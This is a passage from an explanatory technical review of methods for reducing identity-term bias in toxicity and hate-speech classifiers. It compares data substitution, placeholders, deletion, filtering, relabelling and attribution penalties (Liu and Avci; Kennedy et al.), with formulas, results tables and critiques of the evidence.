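- a grammatical tag, so that "Muhammad" becomes "NOUN"
- a broader term from WordNet that already occurs in the training data
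- a random choice among the word and its nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors
- a dummy word whose vector is the average of the word and similar words with the same grammatical role

They tested these on Dixon and colleagues' identity terms and template sentences, adding up the differences in performance between each term and the whole set. The total was 2.79 with no correction and 1.70 with added Wikipedia passages. Grammatical tags reduced it to 1.05 and the averaged vector to 0.63. The best WordNet version reached 1.63, little better than adding passages, and random neighbours raised the total to 3.48.

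These totals cover only the words the researchers replaced. In their survey, Garg, Masud and colleagues asked what happened to the replacement words. Suppose "Muslim" appears in 100 posts, 60 of them hateful, and "being" in another 100, 5 of them hateful. Changing every "Muslim" to "being" leaves 200 posts with "being", 65 of them hateful. The association with hate has moved to a more common word, and the hateful share of posts with "being" has risen from 5% to 32.5%.

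To check whether this happens, they applied the WordNet method to a Twitter dataset and trained a BERT-type model on the result. The method replaced ten words, including "Muslim", "woman" and "Christian", with "being"; five, including "feminist", with "someone"; and six, including "hate" and "freedom", with "state". A measure of bias fell from 0.027 to 0 on the replaced words but rose from 0.002 to 0.016 on the three general words, a result the survey calls "bias shift".

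The demonstration used only one dataset and one model. Garg, Masud and colleagues expect the other replacements to behave the same way but have not tested this. The harm could still be considerable, because "being" and "state" appear in many kinds of harmless posts. Anyone who uses this method should test the replacement words too. An automatic list can also lead to poor replacements, as when the demonstration changed "hate" to "state" and so removed useful evidence.

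### Replacing every term with one placeholder

In a method that Garg, Perot and colleagues call blindness, a program replaces every listed term with the same token, IDENTITY, before the text reaches the model. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" both become "Some people are IDENTITY", so the model always gives them the same score.

The zeros in Liu and Avci's results therefore follow from the method and are not evidence that the classifier has learned anything about context. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model that gives the same answer to every sentence would also score zero. The rise in template AUC from 0.885 to 0.930 is more informative because it required the model to separate toxic sentences from harmless ones.

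On real comments, AUC fell from 0.948 to 0.904 and F1 from 0.728 to 0.607. Liu and Avci suggest that merging all the terms makes it harder for the model to capture the context and may remove other useful information. Among comments with listed terms, the share that were toxic but that the model classified as harmless rose from 5.7% to 8.1%.

But lost names can't explain the whole drop. Over all comments, the share wrongly flagged rose from 1.0% to 1.4%, while among comments with listed terms it fell from 1.1% to 0.8%. The extra false positives must therefore have come from comments without listed terms, whose text the placeholder had not changed. Garg, Perot and colleagues also trained convolutional networks on Wikipedia comments, and found that using a placeholder did not significantly harm accuracy. So a placeholder probably harms accuracy on this kind of data less than Liu and Avci's figures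 suggest.

The method has other weaknesses, which its inventors acknowledge. It has to treat "That's so gay" like "That's so straight", although only the first is a common insult. It cannot match "Christians go to church" with "Jews go to temple", because those sentences differ in more than the group's name. The model can also still be influenced by other words associated with a group, such as "temple".

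### Deleting the terms

Deletion, or word removal, removes even the information that a sentence names a group. Kennedy and colleagues used it as a baseline for their attribution penalty, deleting their listed terms from both training and test texts. They measured F1 on posts from the same site as the training data, and accuracy on *New York Times* articles containing the terms, presuming those articles to be harmless.

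| Model and training data | F1 before | F1 after | News accuracy before | News accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Gab | 67.9 | 63.4 | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| Bag of words, Gab | 59.6 | 53.4 | 75.6% | 89.7% |
| BERT, Stormfront | 55.4 | 54.6 | 92.3% | 92.5% |
| Bag of words, Stormfront | 45.2 | 43.9 | 66.8% | 81.3% |

For BERT trained on Gab, deleting the listed terms cut the number of wrongly flagged articles from about 2,800 to 1,300 out of 12,500. But recall fell from 66.8% to 60.1%, so the model missed about 25 more of the 372 hateful posts in the test set. The 1,300 articles still wrongly flagged had no listed terms left, so other words must have triggered the mistakes.

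BERT trained on Stormfront barely improved, because it rarely flagged the articles to begin with. A team should therefore measure how often its classifier wrongly flags such articles before trying to fix the problem.

Kennedy and colleagues also removed random subsets of their 25 terms, ranging from none to all, from the bag-of-words model. As false positives on the news articles fell, detection of hate on Gab got worse.

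The Gab post claiming that "blacks will always be the most backward race in the world" illustrates the loss. Both "blacks" and "race" are on the list. Without them, the sentence reads "will always be the most backward in the world", which could be about something other than a group of people. Toxicity detection probably suffers less, since a crude personal insult is usually still rude without the name of a group.

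### Filtering and relabelling

The methods so far treat the labels on the original comments as correct and keep all of the examples, including those that teach a model to take shortcuts. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, studied both problems using 86,000 tweets and RoBERTa, a model of the same type as BERT. They used word lists mainly to measure the results.

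Two of their methods filtered the data to a third of its size. One, AFLite, discards examples that very simple classifiers get right, on the theory that these can be solved by spotting a word. The other, DataMaps, tracks a model's confidence in the correct label during training and sorts examples by how high that confidence is and how much it varies. The researchers compared subsets of easy, ambiguous and hard examples. The next table gives false positive rates on inoffensive tweets that mention a minority group.

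| Training data | Correlation between group mentions and toxic label | False positive rate on group mentions | Accuracy on all tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 0.045 | 10.2% | 94.2% |
| Random third | 0.035 | 9.3% | 94.1% |
| AFLite | 0.043 | 11.3% | 93.9% |
| Ambiguous third | 0.013 | 7.4% | 94.3% |
| Hard third | 0.008 | 6.3% | 94.5% |
| Easy third | 0.077 | 5.9% | 94.0% |

Training on the hard examples cut false positives by four points without reducing accuracy. But the test set had only 602 tweets that mentioned identity terms, so the improvement is at most 24 tweets.

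The easy examples had the strongest link between group names and toxicity, yet the model trained on them made the fewest false positives. It was also worse at classifying these tweets overall, with F1 falling from 89.8 to 86.8. Zhou and colleagues conclude that weakening an association in the data does not necessarily weaken it in the model. Word counts alone therefore cannot show whether any method that balances them has worked.

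The team also trained RoBERTa alongside a simple model that was given only the listed trigger words, so that RoBERTa would rely on other evidence. This lowered false positives on swear words from 65% to about 44%, but false positives on group mentions rose to between 11% and 14%, and overall accuracy dropped to about 90%.

The researchers tried relabelling on tweets in African American English, which annotators tend to mark as toxic when they aren't. They had GPT-3, an early large language model, rewrite these tweets in the English more typical of white Americans. If a classifier labelled the rewritten version harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of 8,260 tweets. Three of the researchers reviewed 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them on average.

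Relabelling reduced false positives on tweets in African American English from 16.8% to 12.7%, compared with 13.7% for the best filter. In a separate set of tweets whose authors had reported their race, the original model flagged 12.6% of those by African Americans and 7.2% of those by white people. Relabelling narrowed that gap from 5.4 points to 3.7, while the hard third left it at 5.3.

The researchers conclude that correcting labels works better than trying to remove bias from a model trained on bad ones. Their evidence concerns dialect, though, and does not directly apply to identity terms. They note that rewriting a tweet in another dialect should preserve its meaning, but swapping one group's name for another changes it. They also warn against using GPT-3 to rewrite tweets in practice, because its training data probably contained little African American English and it could add toxic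 language. They recommend recruiting speakers of the dialect to label the tweets.

### Choosing a method

It is worth reading a sample of the examples labelled toxic for each common term before changing the data. If many are harmless, the labels need correcting, and adding or weighting examples would leave the errors in place.

If the labels are sound, adding harmless examples is a sensible default because it removes no data and had little effect on overall performance in both the Wikipedia and the Twitter experiments. The new text should resemble what the classifier will read in use, and the team should check the results for each term on real posts. If no such text exists, weighting comments by both label and term is the better option, as long as the data has a fair number of harmless examples for each term. Raising the weight of every comment that names a group does not remedy this bias.

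Filtering needs a large dataset. Garg, Masud and colleagues did not try it on two smaller Twitter collections because keeping a third of the data would have left only about 5,000 tweets in one and 8,000 in the other.

A placeholder makes sense when an operator must guarantee that swapping one listed name for another never changes a score, and when the task is to detect general rudeness more than attacks on groups. A more general word keeps more of the meaning but gives no such guarantee, and it requires extra tests for bias shift. Deletion is useful mainly as a simple baseline for judging other methods. In a deployed hate-speech detector, it is defensible only if wrongly flagging harmless text is much worse than missing hate.

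## Penalising reliance on listed words: Liu and Avci (2019)

Changing the training data reduces a classifier's reliance on group names only indirectly. To reduce it directly, Liu and Avci, two researchers at Google, left the Wikipedia comments unchanged and added a penalty to training that grows when a listed word contributes to the toxicity score. Calculating the penalty requires a numerical measure of each word's contribution, called its attribution.

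### Integrated gradients

Bag-of-words logistic regression gives each word a fixed weight, but in a neural network the contribution of "gay" depends on the other words in the text. An obvious substitute for a fixed weight is the gradient, which is how fast the score changes when the word's vector changes slightly.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show why gradients can mislead. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, although it is the only reason the score is 1. Similarly, small changes to the input hardly move a toxicity score that is already close to 1.

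Their solution, integrated gradients, starts from an uninformative input, moves in a straight line to the real one, and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$IG_i(x,x')=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $f$ is the model's score, $x$ is the real input, $x'$ is the uninformative one, and $\alpha$ is how far along the line from $x'$ to $x$ the gradient is measured. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives the correct attribution of 1.

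For text, $x$ is all the word vectors joined end to end, and a word's attribution is the sum of the attributions of the numbers in its vector. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend vectors of zeros as the uninformative input, because training tends to give unimportant words small vectors. In practice, a program averages the gradient at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the exact answer, and Liu and Avci used 50.

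The attributions always add up to the difference between the scores for the real input and the uninformative one, a property called completeness. If training reduces the attribution of "gay", then either the score falls or the attributions of other words rise.

### The penalty

Liu and Avci give each word $i$ a target $t_i$ and add up the squared gaps between attributions and targets. They call the total the prior loss, because it expresses what the developer believes about the words before training:

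$$L_{\text{prior}}=\sum_i (a_i-t_i)^2$$

Each identity term on the list has a target of 0. Every other word has its current attribution $a_i$ as its target, so its gap is always zero and the model can use it freely.

Training then minimises a joint loss, the ordinary training error plus the prior loss times a weight $\lambda$ (lambda):

$$L_{\text{joint}}=L_{\text{error}}+\lambda L_{\text{prior}}$$

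The ordinary error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. Because the only labels are toxic and harmless, the penalty needs to apply only to the toxicity score.

For example, the harmless sentence "She is Muslim" contains the listed word "Muslim". All the numbers below are invented. The uninformative input scores 0.10, and the attributions of the three words add up to the rest of the sentence's score.

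| | "She" | "is" | "Muslim" | Toxicity score | Ordinary error | Prior loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training with the penalty | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 1.24 | 0.36 |
| After | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.0001 |

Only "Muslim" counts towards the prior loss, which is 0.60² before and 0.01² after.

The researchers tried powers of ten from 1 to 100 million for $\lambda$ and chose one million, which gave the best F1 on a separate set of comments. At that weight, the penalty in the example falls from 360,000 to 100, still hundreds of times the ordinary error. The two become comparable only when an attribution shrinks to about 0.001, where the penalty is 1. In effect, this setting nearly prevents the model from using listed words. Weights are hard to compare between projects, though. *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026)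 describes a similar penalty with a weight of only 0.1, but it averages the squared attributions of suspect words instead of adding them up.

The penalty does not depend on the comment's label, so it applies to "Muslim" in a toxic comment as much as in a harmless one. It discourages both positive and negative attributions.

The penalty also affects combinations of words. Suppose a network adds 0.6 to the score only when "hate" and a group's name occur together, and computes this by multiplying two signals, one for each word. Integrated gradients gives each word half the credit, or 0.3, so the name is penalised even though the network has used it in context. The network can avoid the penalty by raising the score for "hate" whatever its target. Like deleting the names, this probably does less harm to toxicity detection than to hate-speech detection.

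### What changed in the scores

In Liu and Avci's experiment, the penalty lowered the score for "I am gay" from 0.915 to 0.141 and raised the score for "I am straight" from 0.085 to 0.144, making the two scores almost equal.

The full experiment used 95,692 comments for training, 32,128 for choosing settings and 31,866 for testing. The model was a convolutional network that read at most the first 100 words of a comment and kept only words occurring at least five times. The researchers trained each version five times, with ten passes through the data each time, and averaged the results. They also fine-tuned models that had finished ordinary training, using two more passes with the joint loss.

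| Measure | Ordinary training | Penalty from the start | Penalty added by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, all real comments | 0.948 | 0.960 | 0.954 |
| F1, all real comments | 0.728 | 0.752 | 0.720 |
| AUC, real comments with listed terms | 0.910 | 0.949 | 0.940 |
| F1, real comments with listed terms | 0.692 | 0.697 | 0.660 |
| AUC, template sentences | 0.885 | 0.952 | 0.925 |
| Summed false positive gaps, templates | 2.77 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
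| Summed false negative gaps, templates | 3.51 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

The penalty almost eliminated the false positive gaps, which the researchers call the false positive equality difference. It therefore came close to the equal treatment that a placeholder guarantees, without the placeholder's weaker performance on real comments.

A model that ignores group names can easily classify the templates, because the other words show whether a sentence is toxic. The harmless templates include "Being ___ is wonderful" and the toxic ones include "You are a moronic ___". A high AUC on such sentences doesn't show that the model can recognise an attack whose meaning depends on who the target is.

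The gain in AUC on real comments is small, at 0.012 over all comments. Liu and Avci report a maximum variance of 0.012 for these results, but they probably mean a standard deviation, since a variance that large would imply swings of about 0.11 between runs. Because the gain is no larger than that standard deviation, it is safer to conclude that the penalty did no harm than that it improved the classifier.

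For comments with listed terms, the AUC gain was larger, but the number of mistakes hardly changed. Out of 1,000 such comments, the number wrongly flagged fell from about 11 to 8, and the number of toxic ones missed rose from 57 to 58. The F1 scores imply that roughly 130 of the 1,000 were toxic, so both models missed more than 40% of the toxic comments. On real comments, missed toxic comments far outnumbered the false positives that the penalty was meant to reduce. The penalty mainly improved how the model ranked comments, which matters most where moderators review the highest-scoring ones first.

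As intended, the average attribution for "gay" in the test comments fell from 0.272 to 0.000, and for "queer" from 0.071 to 0.000. "Lesbian" started at only 0.012, so the ordinary model's bias was very uneven across the list. Averages near zero could hide positive and negative values that cancel out, but the template results make large hidden values unlikely.

### What happened to the word "gay"

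Liu and Avci also looked at which words had vectors closest to that of "gay". After ordinary training, the ten nearest were nearly all swear words and insults, along with "pathetic". After training with the penalty, the nearest was the blank token that fills out short comments to the network's fixed length, and others included "tweaking", "heartening", "desire" and "ridiculous". The neighbours of "homosexual" changed from insults to words such as "scorecard", "nitrites" and "gubernatorial".

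Liu and Avci blocked the penalty from adjusting these vectors directly, partly because the calculation would have been slow and partly because it would have broken the mathematical guarantees of integrated gradients. The penalty changed the rest of the network, and the vectors then adapted through the ordinary training error.

Liu and Avci describe the new vectors as "inherently unbiased" but admit that their quality is lower than one would expect of general-purpose vectors. The neighbours of "gay" suggest that the network had stopped associating the word with abuse but had not learned what it means. A vector close to the blank token is nearly the same as no word at all. Liu and Avci similarly liken a placeholder to "hard ablation" (outright removal) and their own method to "soft ablation". The method is therefore further from Kennedy and colleagues' aim of interpreting a name in context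 than the scores alone suggest.

### Cost and fine-tuning

Ordinary training took one minute on a single Nvidia V100 graphics processor, and training with the penalty took 30. The penalty takes longer because, for each comment, the program computes gradients at 50 points and then works out how changing the network would change them. Cutting the number of points to 10 reduced the time to six minutes, but Liu and Avci do not report how this affected bias. The model trained with the penalty also needed more passes through the data to reach its best performance.

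Half an hour of training is manageable, but thirty times the usual training time could be prohibitive for a large language model. Fine-tuning helps because a team can run the slow part for just two passes. It removed almost all of the gaps on the templates but lowered recall somewhat. Out of 1,000 real comments with listed terms, the fine-tuned model missed 64 toxic ones, compared with 57 for the ordinary model. For a classifier already in use, it makes sense to try fine-tuning first and retrain from scratch only if the extra misses matter.

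Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, propose a calculation that takes less compute. They start from a random training example, rather than always from the same uninformative input, and compute the gradient at a random point on the line. One such sample per example is enough, because the errors average out over many training steps. They tested this on images, gene data and medical records, but not on hate speech.

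They also object that Liu and Avci did not clearly demonstrate an advantage over penalising plain gradients, the method Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez used in 2017. The objection is fair, because although Liu and Avci argue that plain gradients explain models inaccurately, they compare their penalty only with ordinary training, a placeholder and weighting. Their experiment shows that an attribution penalty can work, but not that integrated gradients are worth the extra computation.

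### Raising the attribution of toxic words

The same formula can also push a model towards certain words. In a second experiment, Liu and Avci listed words that are usually toxic and gave them a target of 1 instead of 0. They wanted to help a classifier trained on few examples, so they cut the training data to as little as 1%. That leaves about 960 comments, about 90 of them toxic, and many common insults will appear in only a few comments or none. They set $\lambda$ to 100,000.

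The table gives the average attributions of two of the listed words in the test comments.

| Training data | "moron", ordinary | "moron", target 1 | "hell", ordinary | "hell", target 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (about 960 comments) | −0.002 | 0.044 | −0.002 | 0.035 |
| 5% (about 4,800) | 0.002 | 0.462 | 0.002 | 0.673 |
| 10% (about 9,600) | 0.077 | 0.290 | 0.076 | 0.624 |

None of these came near the target of 1. Because of completeness, the attributions in a comment cannot add up to more than 1, so two insults in the same comment can both reach 1 only if other words have strongly negative attributions. The target therefore serves more to raise the attributions of listed words than to set a value they should reach.

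The penalty improved accuracy by a wide margin with 1% and 5% of the data, and by less as the data grew. The attributions show that the ordinary model had learned almost nothing about "moron" or "hell" from 5% of the comments, so the list supplied missing information. With 10%, the model had begun to learn from the examples that such words signal toxicity, so the list added less new information.

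Liu and Avci also compared both models with a simple rule that flags any comment containing a word on the toxic list. The rule outperformed both models on the smallest datasets, but both overtook it with more data. A team with fewer than a thousand labelled comments might therefore do better to use the word list directly until it has collected more.

Recent work has extended this use of attributions. *ToxiTrace* (2026) describes a method for Chinese text that raises the gradients of toxic words and lowers those of the other words in the same sentence. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) takes its training target from words that people marked as the reason for a hateful label, so a word can matter in one post and not in another. Liu and Avci had suggested a similar approach, penalising attributions to words that annotators had not marked as relevant.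 This avoids a fixed list, but someone has to mark up every hateful example.

### Limits and a later test

Liu and Avci concede three limits. Their classifier gives little weight to an identity term even when someone uses the term itself as an insult. Someone has to supply the list by hand. They measured bias with synthetic sentences, which may reflect the biases of the people who wrote them.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for integrated gradients, zero attribution does not in general mean that the model ignores the feature. This is a difficulty for Erion and colleagues' view that a feature with zero attribution is much less likely to affect a prediction than one with a small gradient. Suppose the score rises as a word's vector moves along a line away from zero, then falls back to its starting value. The gradients along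 the line cancel out and the attribution is zero, yet a slightly different vector would change the score.

A model trained to reduce its attributions could therefore do so without becoming fair. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend checking more directly, by changing the input many times and observing the model's output. Liu and Avci's template test does this with group names, so its results are better evidence of fairness than the attributions that training had pushed towards zero.

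Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tried a similar penalty with integrated gradients on BERT, using real online comments that mention black or white people. The difference in false negative rates between the two groups shrank from 8.9 percentage points to between 2.1 and 3.4, depending on the version of the penalty. But the difference in false positive rates grew from 1.0 point to between 3.3 and 3.7, and accuracy fell by at most about one point. Swapping one group for the other changed the model's confidence by an average of about 3.0 points, down from 3.6.

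Some figures in their table are identical for two different measures, which may be a copying error, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. They also used much smaller weights than Liu and Avci, at most 100, and chose among them by balancing accuracy against fairness. Even so, both versions of the penalty widened the false positive gap, which had almost vanished on the templates. A team using the method should check both kinds of error on real comments for each group.

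Wang and colleagues also found that integrated gradients became less useful for detecting the remaining bias after training with gradient-based penalties. Occlusion, which hides a word and measures how much the score changes, remained reliable, so it is a better choice for auditing a model trained this way.

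## Penalising reliance on listed words in BERT: Kennedy et al. (2020) and later checks

Training with Liu and Avci's penalty was slow, even on a small convolutional network, because it required gradients of gradients. Kennedy and colleagues wanted a similar penalty for BERT, a far larger model, so they needed a faster way to measure how much a word contributes to a score.

Kennedy et al. (2020) hide each listed word and measure how much the model's score changes, rather than calculating gradients for the word. This requires only a few extra scores, which ordinary training can adjust.

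### Occlusion

To measure a word's contribution by occlusion, a program replaces the word with a blank padding token, runs the classifier again and subtracts the new score from the old one:

$$\phi(w,x)=s(x)-s(x\setminus w)$$

Here $x$ is the text, $x\setminus w$ is the same text with the word $w$ hidden, and $s$ is the score. For $s$, Kennedy and colleagues use the model's raw score for hate minus its raw score for non-hate, before the model converts them into probabilities. An $s$ of 0 means a 50% probability of hate, 2 means 88% and −3 means 5%.

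The attribution that occlusion gives a word depends on the rest of the sentence. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a film review containing "not interesting". Hiding "interesting" makes the review less negative, so occlusion gives this favourable word a negative attribution. That is accurate for the sentence, but it doesn't show what "interesting" contributes on its own.

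### Sampling and occlusion

To isolate a word's own contribution, Jin, Wei and colleagues repeat the measurement with different neighbouring words, a method they call sampling and occlusion. They train a language model on the classifier's training texts and use it to generate replacements for the words around the target. For each set of replacements, a program measures how the score changes when it hides the target, and then it averages the changes:

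$$\phi(w)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[s(x^{(k)})-s(x^{(k)}\setminus w)\right]$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the text with the $k$-th set of new neighbours, and $K$ is the number of sets. Words further away stay as they were. Kennedy and colleagues used five sets and a window of five words during training, and 20 sets and a window of 20 words when they analysed finished models.

The averaging seems to bring the measure closer to a word's standalone weight. Jin, Wei and colleagues compared attributions for a BERT model that classified film reviews with the word weights in a bag-of-words model. The correlation was 0.63 for sampling and occlusion, compared with 0.22 for plain occlusion.

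Kennedy and colleagues then add the squared attributions of the listed words to the training error:

$$L=L_{\text{error}}+\alpha\sum_{w\in x\cap S}\phi(w)^2$$

$S$ is the identity-term list, $x\cap S$ is the set of listed words in the text, and $\alpha$ (alpha) sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is the same as Liu and Avci's, except that the target is zero and attributions are calculated differently. Kennedy and colleagues tried strengths of 0.1 and 1.0. These aren't comparable with the strength of one million that Liu and Avci used, partly because a raw score can change by several points when the probability changes by only a fraction of one.

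### Does the penalty leave context alone?

Kennedy and colleagues argue that their penalty removes the weight an identity term carries by itself but still lets the model use the term in combination with its context.

In an invented example, a model scores the sentence "We should get rid of all the Muslims". The score starts at −3, and the model adds 2 for "Muslims", 1 for "get rid of" and another 4 if both occur.

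| Words before the name | Score with "Muslims" | Score with the name hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We should get rid of all the" | 4 | −2 | 6 |
| "We should", then five harmless words | −1 | −3 | 2 |

Plain occlusion gives "Muslims" an attribution of 6, which includes the 4 for the combination. Sampling and occlusion replaces the five words before the name, "get rid of all the", with sampled text and averages the results. If four of five samples are harmless, the attribution is 2 in each, and if the fifth is as hostile as the original, it is 6 there. The average is (4 × 2 + 6) ÷ 5, or 2.8.

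Now suppose that training removes the standalone 2 but keeps the 4 for the combination. The sentence scores 2, so the model still flags it, while a harmless sentence about Muslims scores −3, which is the behaviour Kennedy and colleagues want. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, plain occlusion still gives a penalty of 0.1 × 4², or 1.6, more than ten times the ordinary training error of 0.13. The model could avoid this penalty by giving more weight to "get rid of" in every sentence, including those about weeds. Sampling and occlusion gives an attribution of 0.8 and a penalty of only 0.06, so it puts little pressure on the model to drop the combination.

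The claim therefore holds approximately, but the protection depends on the replacement words. If three of the five were hostile, the penalty would rise to 0.58, and a language model trained on Gab posts may well put hostile words beside "Muslims" often. The protection also covers only words near the name. In "Get rid of them all, and I mean every last one of the Muslims", the hostile phrase lies outside the five-word window before the name, so it stays in place in every version. The penalty then applies to the whole combination of phrase and name, as it does with plain occlusion.

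### Results on Gab, Stormfront and the New York Times

Kennedy and colleagues trained models on 24,353 Gab posts, 2,027 of them hateful, and separately on 7,896 Stormfront sentences, 1,059 of them hateful. A Gab post counted as hateful if annotators judged that it degraded people or called for violence. Because hateful examples were scarce, the researchers gave each one 10 times the weight of a non-hateful one on Gab and 8 times on Stormfront.

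Kennedy et al. tested the models on 1,586 other Gab posts and 1,998 other Stormfront sentences. To measure false positives outside those sites, they used 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing any of the 25 listed terms, or 5,000 containing any of the ten Stormfront terms.

The next table gives averages over 10 training runs, with standard deviations after the ± signs. $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty.

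| Version of BERT | F1, Gab | News accuracy, Gab model | F1, Stormfront | News accuracy, Stormfront model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.9 ± 3.1 | 77.8% ± 4.8 | 55.4 ± 2.9 | 92.3% ± 4.1 |
| Occlusion, α = 0.1 | 64.1 ± 3.2 | 89.4% ± 4.3 | 53.8 ± 1.3 | 95.4% ± 2.3 |
| Sampling and occlusion, α = 0.1 | 69.5 ± 1.3 | 83.2% ± 5.0 | 55.6 ± 1.1 | 93.9% ± 3.6 |
| Sampling and occlusion, α = 1.0 | 66.7 ± 2.5 | 90.1% ± 2.6 | 55.0 ± 1.1 | 95.4% ± 2.0 |

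With sampling and occlusion at the weaker setting, F1 on Gab rose by 1.6 points. That is about half the standard deviation of ordinary BERT's F1 across runs, so a single pair of runs could easily have shown a drop instead. Averaging over 10 runs reduces the noise, but the gain is still only about one and a half times its standard error (the typical chance error in a difference between two such averages), so it could be due to chance. On Stormfront, F1 barely changed.

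The improvement on news articles is much clearer. For the Gab model, the weaker penalty reduced wrongly flagged articles from about 2,780 to 2,100, and the stronger one reduced them to 1,240, a drop of about seven standard errors. The experiment gives good evidence that the penalty reduced false positives on news without a clear loss of F1, but much weaker evidence for Kennedy and colleagues' claim that it also improved hate detection.

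At the stronger setting, the penalty gave about the same accuracy on news as deleting the listed words, but the model trained with it detected about 35 more of the 372 hateful Gab posts.

Precision on Gab, however, fell from 69.9% to 64.3% at the stronger setting. Together with the recall figures, this implies that the model flagged roughly 143 harmless Gab posts instead of 107. The penalty thus reduced false positives on newspaper articles but added some on Gab, the source of the training data. A team moderating a forum should therefore not choose the strength of the penalty from news accuracy alone.

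The results also fit the worked example. Sampling and occlusion at 1.0 had nearly the same news accuracy as plain occlusion at 0.1, but its F1 was higher by 2.5 points on Gab and 1.2 on Stormfront. Both differences are about one standard deviation, so they only suggest that resampling the neighbours preserves some useful context.

### Which words gained and lost weight

Kennedy and colleagues ranked words by their average attribution in the Gab test posts, before and after training with the penalty. The listed words ranked much lower afterwards, with "Muslim" dropping 1,855 places, "homosexuality" 1,368, "islam" 882 and "jews" 773. As with Liu and Avci's attributions, this shows that the penalty worked as intended but is not independent evidence of fairness.

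The penalty also reduced the model's reliance on some related words that were not on the list. "Mosques" fell by 260 places and "muhammad" by 635. This is useful for harmless posts about religion, but an antisemitic slur also fell, by 90 places in the singular and 190 in the plural. The most heavily weighted slur stayed in first place.

The words that rose into the top 20 included "traitor", "poisoned", "infection", "rotting", "blamed" and "destroys". Kennedy and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned from the context around group names, and many of the words occur in dehumanising language. But "alive", "ought" and "stayed" also entered the top 20, and "stayed" rose 5,606 places. Perhaps it often occurs in posts saying that immigrants should have stayed where they were. A classifier that treats "stayed" as evidence of hate will probably make new mistakes, which may help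 to explain the extra false positives on Gab.

If the new words were better signs of hate in general, one would expect the model to do better on a different site. Kennedy and colleagues tested this by training on one site and measuring F1 on the other:

| Version of BERT | Trained on Gab, tested on Stormfront | Trained on Stormfront, tested on Gab |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 42.8 ± 1.2 | 53.8 ± 5.5 |
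| Sampling and occlusion, α = 0.1 | 41.9 ± 1.0 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| Sampling and occlusion, α = 1.0 | 39.2 ± 2.7 | 56.8 ± 3.9 |

The penalty made the Gab model worse on Stormfront and perhaps made the Stormfront model better on Gab. One possible reason is that the penalty covered 25 words for the Gab model, including "white" and "women", but only ten for the Stormfront model. Results on other tasks have been more favourable. In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) compared penalties that push a model's attributions towards human judgements of which words matter. Across two tasks and six datasets, these penalties had little effect on texts like the training data but could greatly improve performance on other texts.

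Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that their model still cannot reason across sentences. They quote a Gab post that mentions criticism of Donald Trump for calling Haiti, El Salvador and Africa "shitholes", then adds that he was telling the truth. Recognising the insult requires connecting the two sentences. The post contains none of the 25 listed words, so a penalty on those words would not affect how the model learned from it.

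### What the penalty costs

On a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti graphics processor, one pass through the Gab data took 5 minutes with ordinary training, about 12.5 with plain occlusion and just under 20 with sampling and occlusion. Training finished after about three passes, so sampling and occlusion took about an hour in total. It used only 7% more memory than ordinary training.

Kennedy and colleagues contrast this fourfold increase with Liu and Avci's thirtyfold one. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Liu and Avci reduced theirs to sixfold by using fewer points, and Kennedy and colleagues drew only five samples. Occlusion still takes less computation, and it works with any classifier that returns a score.

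A team may also be able to apply the penalty once and reuse the resulting model. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained RoBERTa on Gab with a penalty, then fine-tuned it on Stormfront without one. Its accuracy on news was 81.2%, compared with 77.0% when neither stage had a penalty. F1 on Stormfront was about the same, at 56.4 and 55.8. When the model was trained on Stormfront first and then Gab, penalising the first stage raised news accuracy from 66.7% to 75.3%. Some of the effect evidently survives further training, though the researchers found that penalising the final model directly usually reduces bias more.

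### Repeating the experiment

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues also tested the penalty directly on RoBERTa. Their team included four of the five researchers who wrote Kennedy et al. (2020), so the test was not independent. It used occlusion without resampling the neighbouring words. The false positive gaps in the table compare texts containing particular listed terms with texts overall.

| Measure | Gab, ordinary | Gab, penalty | Stormfront, ordinary | Stormfront, penalty |
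|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, posts from the same site | 49.6 | 43.4 | 53.7 | 51.5 |
| News accuracy | 72.1% | 81.2% | 73.1% | 83.7% |
| False positive gaps, same site | 46.4 | 29.3 | 18.1 | 13.4 |
| False positive gaps, template sentences | 20.0 | 4.2 | 11.5 | 3.8 |

The penalty reduced false positives on every measure, although all of these measures use the words it targeted in training. On Gab, it also lowered F1 by six points, several times the standard deviation. That was about as bad as setting the vectors of the listed words to zero before training, which gave an F1 of 43.8. When the team trained on only half of the Gab data, however, the penalty left F1 unchanged at about 38. The penalty's effect on F1 therefore varies a good deal between set-ups, and results with sampling and occlusion may not hold for the version that needs less computation.

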